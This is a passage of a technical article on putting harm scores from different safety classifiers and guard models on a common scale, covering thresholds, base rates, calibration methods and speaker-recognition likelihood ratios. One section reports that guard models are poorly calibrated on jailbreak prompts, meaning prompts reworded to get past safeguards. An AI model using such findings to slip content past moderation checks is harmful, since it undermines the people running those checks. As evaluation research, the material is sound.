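# Putting harm scores from different safety classifiers on a common scale

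## What harm scores report and why they cannot be compared directly

A safety classifier is a model or service that scores content for harm. Website operators use classifiers to screen comments and images, and chatbot developers use them to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Some classifiers are hosted services, known as moderation APIs, and others are guard models, which are language models trained to judge safety. For each piece of content, a classifier typically returns a harm score, usually between 0 and 1, in each of several categories, such as hate or violence. Each vendor decides what the intermediate values mean, so 0.8 from one vendor need not mean the same as 0.8 from another. The methods for making such scores comparable come largely from educational testing, which has long converted marks on one exam into marks on another, and from biometrics, where operators combine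 match scores from competing vendors.

Users of Perspective API, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity, face this question in December 2026 because the service shuts down at the end of the month, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Moderation API, a competitor, is courting those users with a page titled *Perspective API ends Dec 31. Here is the drop-in alternative*. Its last migration step is "Reuse your existing thresholds — both APIs return 0 to 1 scores." A threshold is the score at or above which a site flags content. For example, the Coral Project's Perspective plugin for its comment software rejects comments scoring above 0.8 by default. A site that followed the advice would apply the same 0.8 threshold to the new vendor's scores.

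The vendor is more careful lower down the page, where its FAQ allows for "minor tuning" of the thresholds. More usefully, it offers customers an engineer who will check the new scores against their historical data. The argument from the shared range is wrong because a range fixes only the two ends of a scale. If any classifier's scores are squared, they still run from 0 to 1 and keep every comment in the same order, so a customer can't tell from the range which version a vendor is selling. But a comment that used to score 0.85 now scores 0.72, and a site that blocks at 0.8 lets it through. The site would have to lower its threshold to 0.64 to get its old behavior back.

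### Thresholds and the errors they produce

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments a day, 200 of which are harmful by its own rules, and flags every comment that scores 0.8 or more.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 196 | 346 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,604 | 9,654 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all content that is harmful, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of harmful content that the classifier fails to flag, here 50 of 200, or 25%. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless content that it flags, here 196 of 9,800, or 2%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

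More than half of the flagged comments in the table are harmless, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%, because harmless comments are much more common than harmful ones. On a forum where 20% of comments are harmful, the same classifier with the same two error rates would flag 1,500 harmful comments and 160 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flags would be correct.

Suppose the first site changes vendors but keeps its threshold of 0.8. If the new classifier scores harmless comments a little higher, so that 6% of them reach the threshold instead of 2%, the site will wrongly flag 588 comments a day instead of 196.

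### What the vendors claim for their scores

Perspective's score estimates how readers would react to a comment. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The developer documentation describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would find the comment toxic, so a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 in 10 people would find it toxic. A March 2020 revision of Google's technical specification for the API describes the same score more loosely, as a "level of confidence in the attribute label". The difference matters when readers disagree about a comment. If half of all readers would find it toxic, the score should be 0.5 under the first description, however confident the model is of that split. The specification also lists percentile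 scores, which rank a comment within a test dataset, but Google advises against using them generally because the dataset may not resemble the customer's own content.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns thirteen scores. OpenAI defines each as "the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category" and warns that model upgrades may force customers to recalibrate. The current guide does not call the scores probabilities, and an earlier version apparently told readers not to interpret them that way. In May 2024, a developer posting as Jimstacy2 (2024) asked on a Microsoft forum how to convert OpenAI's scores into Microsoft's levels, in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*. A Microsoft employee replied with a description of OpenAI's scores that included the sentence "These scores should not be interpreted as probabilities."

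Accuracy figures also do not show what a particular score means. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results by category, but no recommended thresholds or calibration figures. The results are areas under the precision–recall curve, which measure how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. They range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Some of this spread may be due to how rare each category is in the test data, since rarer categories tend to get lower results. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a category could reach 0.950 even if all its scores were below 0.1.

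A score of 0 can mean that the category was never assessed. When a customer submits an image without text, the endpoint returns 0 in the seven categories that support only text, including hate and harassment. A program that reads only the scores will treat the image as harmless in those categories.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades severity instead. *Harm categories* defines eight levels, 0 to 7, which are meant to indicate "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". In the hate category, "I hate cats" is the example for level 0, "I hate you" for level 2, and a call to send an identity group to the gas chambers for level 6. The service can score text on the full scale or on a trimmed one that merges neighboring levels into 0, 2, 4 and 6, but it scores images only on the trimmed scale. The levels are ordered, but their definitions don't establish that the step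 from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 5 to 6.

Severity and confidence are different quantities, and one can be high while the other is low. A mild but unmistakable insult should get high confidence and low severity. The reverse is true of an ambiguous sentence that might be a bomb threat.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes the distinction most clearly. Content filters in its Bedrock service can return 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, and AWS's *Score definitions* calls this number "a property of the content itself, not the certainty of the underlying model". An AWS score of 0.8 therefore measures something different from an OpenAI score of 0.8. But AWS is not consistent across its products. The filters described in its *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* sort content by confidence into NONE, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, so HIGH for hate means that the statement is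 very likely hateful, however mild or extreme it is.

Open guard models usually supply a verdict-token probability. Google's ShieldGemma shows how it works. A developer gives the model a written policy and a user's prompt, and asks whether the prompt violates the policy, with an answer that must start with "Yes" or "No". Google's sample code does not wait for the answer. It reads the model's logits for the two words, which are the raw numbers from which the model computes the chance of each possible next word, and converts them with a function called softmax:

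score = e^Y / (e^Y + e^N)

Here Y is the logit for "Yes" and N the logit for "No". The score depends only on the gap, Y − N. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The score is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes", given one wording of the policy and a choice restricted to two words. It may differ from the share of prompts with that score that actually break the policy. Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, which covers the image version, supplies the scores for both words "to enable classification metrics and calibration", which leaves calibration to the user. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average calibration error of six existing guard models and found values from under 10 percentage points to over 25.

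The remaining type is the ordered label. Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard sorts content into Safe, Controversial and Unsafe, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls severity levels. But the report defines Controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application, and the way the team built the label fits that definition better than it fits the word "severity". They split the training data in half and trained models on each half with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that some models were more likely to label content Unsafe and others Safe. Each half was then labeled by the models trained on the other half, and content on which the strict and loose models disagreed was labeled Controversial. The label therefore marks disagreement about where safe ends and unsafe begins, rather than a medium amount of harm or a 50% chance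 of harm.

Users of Qwen3Guard must decide whether to treat its middle label, Controversial, as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the right choice depends on whose policy they are applying. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and wrong flags, out of 100) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, loose mode scores higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode.

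The same plain-English label can also name opposite settings in different products. AWS's "High" filter strength is its strictest setting because it blocks content classified as harmful with high, medium or low confidence. In Microsoft's Foundry guardrails, a "High" threshold flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's table mistakenly describes the "Low" setting as the least restrictive, although it flags everything from low severity upward.

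### Ranking, scale and construct

Two classifiers can disagree because they rank texts differently, use different numerical scales, or measure different constructs. A construct is the property a score is meant to capture, such as toxicity, hate speech or breach of a given policy.

Classifier A might score three comments at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, while classifier B scores them at 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04. B's scores are A's squared, so they differ only in scale, and a formula can convert between them exactly. Classifier C scores the same comments at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. No rescaling can turn A's scores into C's, because rescaling preserves order and C ranks the first two comments the other way round. A lookup table could swap 0.9 and 0.6, but it would make the same swap for every other comment with those scores, even where it didn't match C's scores. When two classifiers rank comments differently, at least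 one is making mistakes or they are measuring different things, and arithmetic on the scores cannot be used to determine which.

Classifiers can differ in what they measure even where their category names match. Perspective's toxicity score covers rudeness that drives people out of a conversation. OpenAI has no toxicity category. It separates harassment from hate, and reserves hate for attacks based on characteristics such as race or religion, so abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment. It also has a category for advice on committing illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift", which can be polite. Moderation API tells its customers that the Perspective attributes most of them use map one-to-one onto its own categories, with identity attack becoming "identity_hate", but this mapping only pairs names. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* notes that guard models and safety datasets often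 follow divergent policies, which is reason enough to check definitions even where names match.

A difference in what two scores measure can also go unnoticed for a long time. On a forum where the rude comments are mostly also the hateful ones, a toxicity score and a hate score will rank comments in nearly the same order, and a conversion between the two will look sound. The same conversion will produce many false alarms on a sports forum with a lot of swearing and almost no ethnic hatred.

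Rescaling corrects only differences of scale, and it works better from a fine scale to a coarse one than the reverse. Microsoft merges eight levels into four, for example, but nobody can recover the original eight from those four, or spread Qwen3Guard's three labels over a hundred values, because the coarser scales lack the necessary information.

The answer that Jimstacy2 received in 2024 confuses confidence with severity. The Microsoft employee correctly said that no direct mapping exists between OpenAI's scores and Azure's levels, but then offered a rough one and advised testing it: 0 to 0.3 for safe or low severity, 0.3 to 0.7 for medium, and 0.7 to 1 for high. These ranges sort text by how confident the classifier is that it is harmful, not by how severe the harm is. An unmistakable but mild insult would therefore be rated high severity, while an ambiguous bomb threat would be rated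 low.

### A shared score field in any-guardrail

Developers who want to try several classifiers often use a library that hides the differences between them. Any-guardrail, from Mozilla.ai, is a good example because its documentation openly explains how it does this. Its catalog, *Guardrails*, lists about 40 classifiers and judges, 17 of them for content safety. All of them return the same structure with one field named "score", so that, according to *Types*, "application code can swap guardrails without changes". A higher score always means higher risk. The library's reference calls this a "canonical risk axis", and *Taxonomy* calls the score a "calibrated risk value".

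The conversions are on separate pages: *OpenAI Moderation*, *Azure Content Safety*, *ShieldGemma*, *Qwen3Guard*, *Lakera Guard*, *Bedrock Guardrails* and *Llama Guard*. The last column of the table shows what a single rule, "block at 0.8 or above", would catch with each classifier.

| Classifier | Original output | What the library puts in the score field | What "block at 0.8" catches |
|---|---|---|---|
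| OpenAI | 13 confidence scores | The highest of the 13 | Confidence of 0.8 or more in any category |
| Azure | Severity 0–7 in 4 categories | Highest severity divided by 7 | Severity 6 and 7 |
| ShieldGemma | Logits for "Yes" and "No" | Probability of "Yes" | A logit gap of about 1.39 or more |
| Qwen3Guard | Three labels | Safe 0, Controversial 0.5, Unsafe 1 | Unsafe only |
| Lakera Guard | Ordered confidence levels | 1.0 for the most confident, down to 0.2 | The most confident detections |
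| Bedrock Guardrails | Intervened or not | 1 or 0 | Every intervention, whatever the reason |
| Llama Guard | "Safe" or "unsafe", with category codes | Nothing | Nothing |

A program with that rule will run with six of the seven, but it will enforce a different policy with each. With Bedrock, it would block a message for containing a phone number if the customer has configured Bedrock to intervene on personal data, because any intervention produces a score of 1. With Azure, it would allow a level 5 text, which can include direct instructions for harming specific people, because 5 divided by 7 is 0.71. Azure never rates an image above 6, so no image can score above 0.86, and a site that raised the threshold to 0.9 would stop blocking images.

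The library's default thresholds fall at different points on the shared axis. The default is 0.5 for OpenAI and ShieldGemma. For Azure it is severity 2, which is 0.29 on the shared axis. For Qwen3Guard only Safe passes, so the threshold is between 0 and 0.5. These settings may all be sensible for their classifiers, but they don't establish whether equal scores from two classifiers carry equal risk.

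Mozilla.ai is aware of the issue. Its page on Bedrock calls the score there a "binary severity proxy", and the library keeps each vendor's original response alongside the converted one, so no information is lost. Its rules for published benchmark results are stricter. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two results as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software, and the code blocks any other comparison. Almost no two values in the score field would meet a similar rule.

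### What taking the maximum does

Several of these conversions keep only the highest category score, which changes the result in ways that depend on the number of categories.

Suppose that in each of OpenAI's thirteen categories, 1% of harmless texts reach the threshold. A combined score that takes the maximum over the categories reaches the threshold whenever any one category does. It would flag 13% of harmless texts if the false alarms never overlapped, about 12% if they were independent, and 1% if the same texts triggered every category. Real categories overlap to some extent (violence and graphic violence surely do), so the rate would fall between 1% and 13%. With Azure's four categories, the same assumption gives a rate of at most 4%. Two vendors with equally good categories can therefore have quite different false-alarm rates on the combined score just because one divides harm into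 more categories.

The maximum is also no longer the probability of harm, even when each category score is a perfect probability. A text with a 0.4 chance of being harassment and a 0.4 chance of being violent has a chance of somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8 of being at least one of them, depending on how far the two go together. The maximum is 0.4 regardless. And once only the maximum remains, a site that tolerates violence in talk about video games but not harassment can no longer tell the two apart. (Any-guardrail does keep the category scores in a separate field, and that is the field to use.)

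Averaging the category severities, which the Azure wrapper offers as an option, would be worse. A text at severity 7 for violence, the top of Microsoft's scale, and 0 for the other three categories would average 1.75 and pass, because the default threshold is 2.

### Who needs a common scale

An operator that uses one classifier on one kind of content, with a threshold tested on its own traffic, can ignore the problem of comparing scores. Comparability matters in three situations.

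One reason to convert scores is to replace a vendor, as Perspective's users must do now. They need to know which score on the new classifier corresponds to their old threshold. A conversion that is accurate near that threshold may be enough, and sites can collect the data for it cheaply by sending the same comments to both services while they are still running.

An operator who runs several classifiers at once may want a second opinion on borderline posts or an average of two vendors' scores. Both uses require the scores to correspond across their whole range. If one score is a confidence and the other a severity, their average does not measure anything.

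The third situation is applying one written policy across products. A company may use one classifier for comments, another for images and a guard model for its chatbot, and want all three to be equally strict. Writing "block at 0.8" into the policy will not achieve that, and may not even when all the scores come from one vendor. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compared Perspective's scores for German tweets with its scores for their English translations, and found that using the German versions would lead to moderation of four times as many tweets on average. The pattern held across translations, topics and data sources, so the tweets' content is unlikely to explain it. A publisher that used the same Perspective threshold for its German and English editions would therefore moderate the German edition more strictly.

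## Calibrating each score to a probability of harm

Calibration adjusts a classifier's scores so that, of the items scored p, a share p is harmful. A publisher whose German comments score higher than its English ones could check how often comments at each score break its rules. If German comments at 0.9 and English comments at 0.8 are both harmful 60% of the time, both scores become 0.6, and the publisher can treat them alike. Two classifiers calibrated against the same labels share a scale, at least for the kind of content that was labeled.

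Raw scores are often poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small 1990s image classifier with a much deeper modern one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest this happens because, once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce its training loss by making its predictions more extreme.

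### Collecting labels and fitting a map

The operator first draws a sample of its own content, scores it with the classifier, and has people label it under its own policy. A purely random sample wastes labels when harm is rare, since 1,000 comments at a 2% base rate include only about 20 harmful ones. Wu and Resnick (2024), who used crowdworkers' labels to calibrate Perspective in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, suggest sampling by score instead. In their simulations, they labeled up to 200 items from each tenth of the score range. The choice within each band is still random, so the share of harmful items at each score remains accurate. But the full sample contains a far larger share of high-scoring content than the site does, so the operator has to weight each band by its share of real traffic before computing a base rate or an error rate.

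The next step is to fit a map from score to probability that never falls as the score rises. The usual methods work on the score's log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which for ShieldGemma is simply the gap between its two logits. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. With y = 1 for a harmful item and y = 0 for a harmless one, the three common methods are:

| Method | Formula | What the labels must determine |
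|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | p = σ(z / T) | One number, T |
| Platt scaling | p = σ(az + b) | Two numbers, a and b |
| Isotonic regression | p = f(s), where f is the non-decreasing step function that minimizes the sum of (f(s) − y)² | The height and position of every step |

A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. With T = 2, for example, a ShieldGemma score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Because T is the only number to estimate, a hundred labels can be enough to improve calibration. But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so temperature scaling can't correct a classifier that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

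Platt scaling can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, because the constant b moves all the log-odds up or down together. It needs somewhat more data, and enough examples of both harmful and harmless content. For both methods, the operator picks the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. It merges neighboring scores into groups until the share of harmful items never falls from one group to the next. This flexibility requires many labels, because each group's share is estimated only from the labels in that group. A share estimated from 200 labels has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points, so ten groups with that precision require 2,000 labels.

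An operator doesn't need to fit a curve for classifiers that return levels, such as Azure's severity 4 or Qwen3Guard's Controversial. It can label a sample at each level and use the share that breaks its policy as that level's probability of harm. This probability doesn't measure how severe the harm is, so an operator that cares about severity should keep the original level too.

Finally, the operator tests the map on labeled content not used to fit it. The standard plot for this is a reliability diagram, which shows the observed share of harmful items against the predicted probability. For a well-calibrated classifier, the points lie along the diagonal. All these methods depend on the fitting data, the test data and future traffic being alike. Like any rescaling, they also cannot correct a classifier that ranks items poorly.

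### Expected calibration error

Most studies summarize the diagram in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They take the classifier's verdict on each item and its confidence in that verdict, so a text with a 10% probability of harm counts as a "harmless" verdict with 90% confidence. They then sort the items into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

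where n_b is the number of items in bin b and n the total. An ECE of 10% means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

A classifier can have a low ECE even when its high scores are very misleading. On the site with 10,000 comments a day from the earlier example, 346 comments reached the threshold of 0.8, and 150 of those were harmful. If the flagged comments score 0.9 on average, the scores imply that 90% of them are harmful, but only 43% are. This large gap adds just 1.6 percentage points to the ECE because flagged comments are only 3.5% of the total. A classifier that gave every comment on this site a score of 0.02 would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for telling harmful comments from harmless ones.

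In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the ranked models, 0.127, but also the highest miss rate. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, 0.368, and nearly all of its error came from harmless items. Because it flags too much, the error in its confidence was only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones.

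### Why the probability depends on the base rate

Suppose an operator calibrates a classifier on a test set that is half harmful, and finds that 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are harmful. At that score, harmful texts outnumber harmless ones by 4 to 1. Since the set contains equal numbers of each, a harmful text is four times as likely as a harmless one to score 0.8, so the likelihood ratio of that score is 4.

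Now the operator uses the classifier on a site where 1% of content is harmful. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds of harm are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds of harm given the score = likelihood ratio × odds of harm beforehand

The resulting odds are 4 to 99, a probability of 4/103, or about 3.9%. If the operator believed the 80% figure and blocked content at that score, about 96 of every 100 blocked items would be harmless.

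| Base rate | Probability of harm when the likelihood ratio is 4 | Likelihood ratio needed for an 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 4 |
| 20% | 50% | 16 |
| 2% | 7.5% | 196 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 396 |

An operator who knows both base rates can make this correction without new labels. In log-odds, moving from a 50% base rate to 1% subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from every score. Platt scaling can make this shift through its intercept b, which temperature scaling lacks.

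The example is close to Perspective's actual design. According to 2017 technical documentation cited in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Google's Jigsaw unit normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If that normalization worked, a Perspective score of 0.8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4, and it means an 80% chance of toxicity only on a site where half of all comments are toxic.

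Wu and Resnick estimated that 7.75% of comments on news topics were toxic on Reddit in 2022, 9.39% on Twitter and 12.93% on YouTube. At those base rates, a likelihood ratio of 4 gives probabilities of 25%, 29% and 37%. A comment that just crosses the Coral plugin's default threshold of 0.8 would therefore probably be non-toxic on all three platforms. These probabilities are rough because they assume that toxic and non-toxic comments on each platform resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset. Hartmann and colleagues consider the scores uncalibrated to any real-world quantity, whether prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators.

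### When the likelihood ratio carries over

The likelihood ratio is easier to reuse on a new site than the probability of harm because it leaves out the base rate, which each site can estimate for itself. But it still depends on the kinds of text being scored, so it carries over only if the scores of harmful texts have the same distribution on both sites, and so do the scores of harmless texts.

That is plausible when the same trolls post twice as much. The harmful comments are the same kind as before, so the likelihood ratios don't change and the probability of harm rises at every score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers small, fast classifiers, works through a similar case in which a wave of adversarial content raises the unsafe share to 35% and the classifier's old probabilities become too low.

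The assumption fails if the forum opens a politics board and receives many more heated comments that score around 0.5, and half of these are still harmful. The original calibration curve is still right in this case, so raising the probabilities to match the higher base rate would overstate the harm.

Wu and Resnick simulated both situations. They calibrated a strong and a weak classifier on one dataset, then estimated the share of positive items (here, harmful ones) in a second dataset with a different mix.

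| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable score distributions | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong assumption makes the result worse by 3 to 7 percentage points with the strong classifier and by 36 to 65 with the weak one. An operator moving from a balanced benchmark to live traffic should generally correct for the base rate, because a drop from 50% to 1% or 2% is too large to ignore. The operator should then check the result by labeling a few hundred items from the new traffic, especially if the classifier is weak.

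### How well guard models are calibrated

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models on twelve public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, the most thorough study of guard models. They left out moderation APIs because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". For the six models that can classify users' prompts, average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On chatbot responses, all nine models fell between 11.4% and 28.0%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were clearly overconfident, with most of their verdicts at 90% confidence or more. The Llama Guard family's mistakes were mostly harmful content confidently classified as safe.

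Some of this error comes from the benchmarks' base rates. About 13% of the prompts in ToxicChat are harmful, while two other datasets contain only harmful prompts. No single set of probabilities could be right for all of them without a correction. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, one of the all-harmful sets. The average of such figures is little help in predicting how the model would do on a particular site.

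Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers have reworded or padded to get past a model's safeguards. The six models' ECE averaged 37% on HarmBench's ordinary prompts and 51% on a set of jailbreak prompts from the same source. WildGuard classified the jailbreak prompts very well, with an F1 score of 92.8, but its ECE was still 34.9%. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since calibration error was high for both short and long jailbreaks.

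Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores by fitting a temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applying it to the other datasets. This lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, though by at most 3.3 points, and it barely helped on prompts. The results were much better when they fitted the temperature on just 100 examples from the training half of the dataset they were testing on. Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature.

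They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. The user gives the model a blank input, such as a single space, and records the probabilities it returns for "safe" and "unsafe". The user then divides the model's probabilities for each real text by these, on the assumption that any difference between the two on a blank input is bias. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On the jailbreak prompts, it lowered the six-model average from 51% to 44%, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 49%.

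For WildGuard, however, contextual calibration raised the average error on ordinary prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by about 200 for every text. This helped on the datasets where every prompt is harmful, and the ECE there fell almost to zero. On OpenAI's dataset, where 31% of prompts are harmful, the ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. A correction without labels implicitly assumes a base rate of harm, and the rate assumed here was far too high for normal content.

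Newer models classify better but are not reliably better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* tested 13 models, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, with an average area under the precision–recall curve of 94.1 out of 100, but its ECE was 13.8%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, ranked texts slightly less well (92.7) but had the lowest ECE, at 8.8%.

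LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, whereas other guard models predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". Its raw score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is an estimated log-likelihood ratio. It converts this score to a probability by assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so a site where 1% of texts are unsafe would need to make the same correction as for Perspective.

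The comparison uses the rival models' raw scores, so it doesn't show that they would still do worse after calibration. Simple calibration can help a lot. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE of a guard model for images and text from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Reported ECEs also depend on the testers' choices. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 28.8%, while Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, report 4.5%. The gap is probably due to different treatment of Qwen3Guard's Controversial label. *Safety Reconstructed* counts it as unsafe. Pham and colleagues' much higher F1 score on the same data suggests that they counted it as safe, which fits OpenAI's policy better.

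### Calibration on new kinds of input

A guard model that is well calibrated for chat messages may be poorly calibrated for other inputs, such as logs of an AI agent using software tools. Pham and colleagues tested six public guard models on agent logs and on two benchmarks that supply their own written policies. Each model had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these three tests.

Their own model, UniGuard, is a small Qwen3Guard trained further on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent log. The training penalizes the model when its confidence on one form exceeds its reliability across the others, and penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. UniGuard's ECE on the three benchmarks was between 6% and 10%. Without the confidence penalty, it was between 25% and 38%, though the F1 scores hardly changed. Temperature scaling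 alone reduced ECE to between 12% and 22%.

They also tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on development data would carry over to new benchmarks. The model would decide a case alone if its confidence was above the threshold, and otherwise pass it to a human or a stronger model. They chose a threshold that let the model decide at least 80% of the development cases. With the confidence penalty, the model decided 73% to 78% of cases on the new benchmarks. Without the penalty, it decided only 34% to 42%, so reviewers would have received more than half of all cases instead of the planned fifth. Calibration made the workload predictable, but the uncalibrated model was more accurate on the cases it did decide, with F1 scores of 80 to 88 compared with 67 to 82, because it kept only the easy ones.

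Customers of closed services can't retrain the model, but they can train a second model to estimate when the first is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such second models on datasets they had not seen. Even the best pairing had an ECE of 0.206, although the second models were still good at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones. An operator moving to new content can therefore often keep the ranking but should expect to refit the probabilities.

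### Likelihood ratios in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition systems compare two recordings and score how likely they are to come from the same person. The field faced the base-rate problem early, because the share of true matches differs greatly between a bank's phone line and a police investigation. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) describes how the field's standards changed. Researchers began testing calibration over a range of operating points in about 2004, although evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST judged it at a single operating point through 2010, so a team needed only one good threshold. In 2012, NIST stopped requiring yes-or-no decisions and began requiring likelihood ratios.

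With a calibrated likelihood ratio, a user can compute the right threshold from the base rate and how serious each type of error is, and can more easily combine the outputs of several systems. The usual method is to fit a and b by logistic regression, as in Platt scaling, and then remove the effect of the fitting data's base rate, so that the output is a log-likelihood ratio rather than a probability.

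van Leeuwen and Brümmer define good calibration by the rule that "the LR of the LR is the LR". In moderation terms, a likelihood ratio of 4 should turn up four times as often among harmful texts as among harmless ones. It follows that the likelihood ratios of harmless texts should average exactly 1. An operator can check this with harmless texts alone, and an average well above 1 means that the classifier overstates the evidence for harm.

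The field's standard error measure is Cllr, the cost of the log-likelihood ratio, which Brümmer and du Preez proposed in 2006, according to *Joint PLDA for Simultaneous Modeling of Two Factors* (2018). For a safety classifier it would be

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over harmful texts + average of log₂(1 + LR) over harmless texts]

The penalty for a likelihood ratio of 4 is 0.32 if the text is harmful and 2.32 if it is harmless. A likelihood ratio of 396 on a harmless text has a penalty of 8.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A perfect system scores 0. A system that always returns a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no evidence and scores 1, and any score above 1 is worse than having no classifier.

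Cllr has two advantages over ECE for comparing vendors. It averages harmful and harmless texts separately, so the base rate of the test set doesn't affect it. It also penalizes confident errors, which ECE can hide. In *Safety Reconstructed*, for example, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE (12.7% and 12.6%), but Llama Guard 4's log loss, which is closely related to Cllr, is more than three times as high.

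The equal weighting may not suit very rare harms. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) also uses a version of Cllr for a 1% base rate. Training its system on that version improved results at 1% without hurting them at 50%.

A tester can also use Cllr to separate poor calibration from poor ranking. Applying isotonic regression to the test set itself gives the lowest Cllr that any order-preserving map could achieve, and anything above that minimum is due to miscalibration. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted a calibration on about 427,000 comparisons from NIST's 2008 evaluation and applied it to 10 million from 2010. The average Cllr was 0.376 and the lowest achievable was 0.370, so almost all of the average Cllr came from ranking errors.

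That success depended on two evaluations having similar telephone recordings. *A Speaker Verification Backend for Improved Calibration Performance across Varying Conditions* (2020) compared several calibration sets on more varied recordings and found that none was best for every test.

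## Restating scores as false-alarm rates

An operator needs labeled examples of harmful content to calibrate a classifier, and these are scarce on most sites. Biometrics vendors often report scores on a scale that needs no such examples. When a face or fingerprint system compares two samples, it computes a raw similarity score. The vendor then replaces this score with the share of comparisons between different people that would score at least as high. This share is called the false match rate, and it is the biometric counterpart of the false-alarm rate.

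The rates are tiny, so vendors usually report their logarithm. Aware's *Comparison Scores* defines the company's score as

s = −log₁₀(false match rate)

On Aware's scale, a score of 2 means that 1 in 100 non-matching comparisons would score that high, and a score of 4 means 1 in 10,000. Aware's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a threshold of 4 to customers with no requirements of their own. *Concepts*, from the fingerprint software company Innovatrics, gives its score as approximately −10 × log₁₀(false accept rate), so an Innovatrics score of 40 corresponds to an Aware score of about 4.

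The correspondence holds only if both vendors' rates are right for the customer's data. Innovatrics measured its thresholds on 200,000 non-matching pairs from an optical scanner and tells customers to validate the thresholds on their own data. The choice of finger also matters, because index fingers tend to score higher than little fingers.

A support page from Innovatrics shows why customers should write down the rate they want as well as the threshold. The same rate has corresponded to very different raw scores over the product's history:

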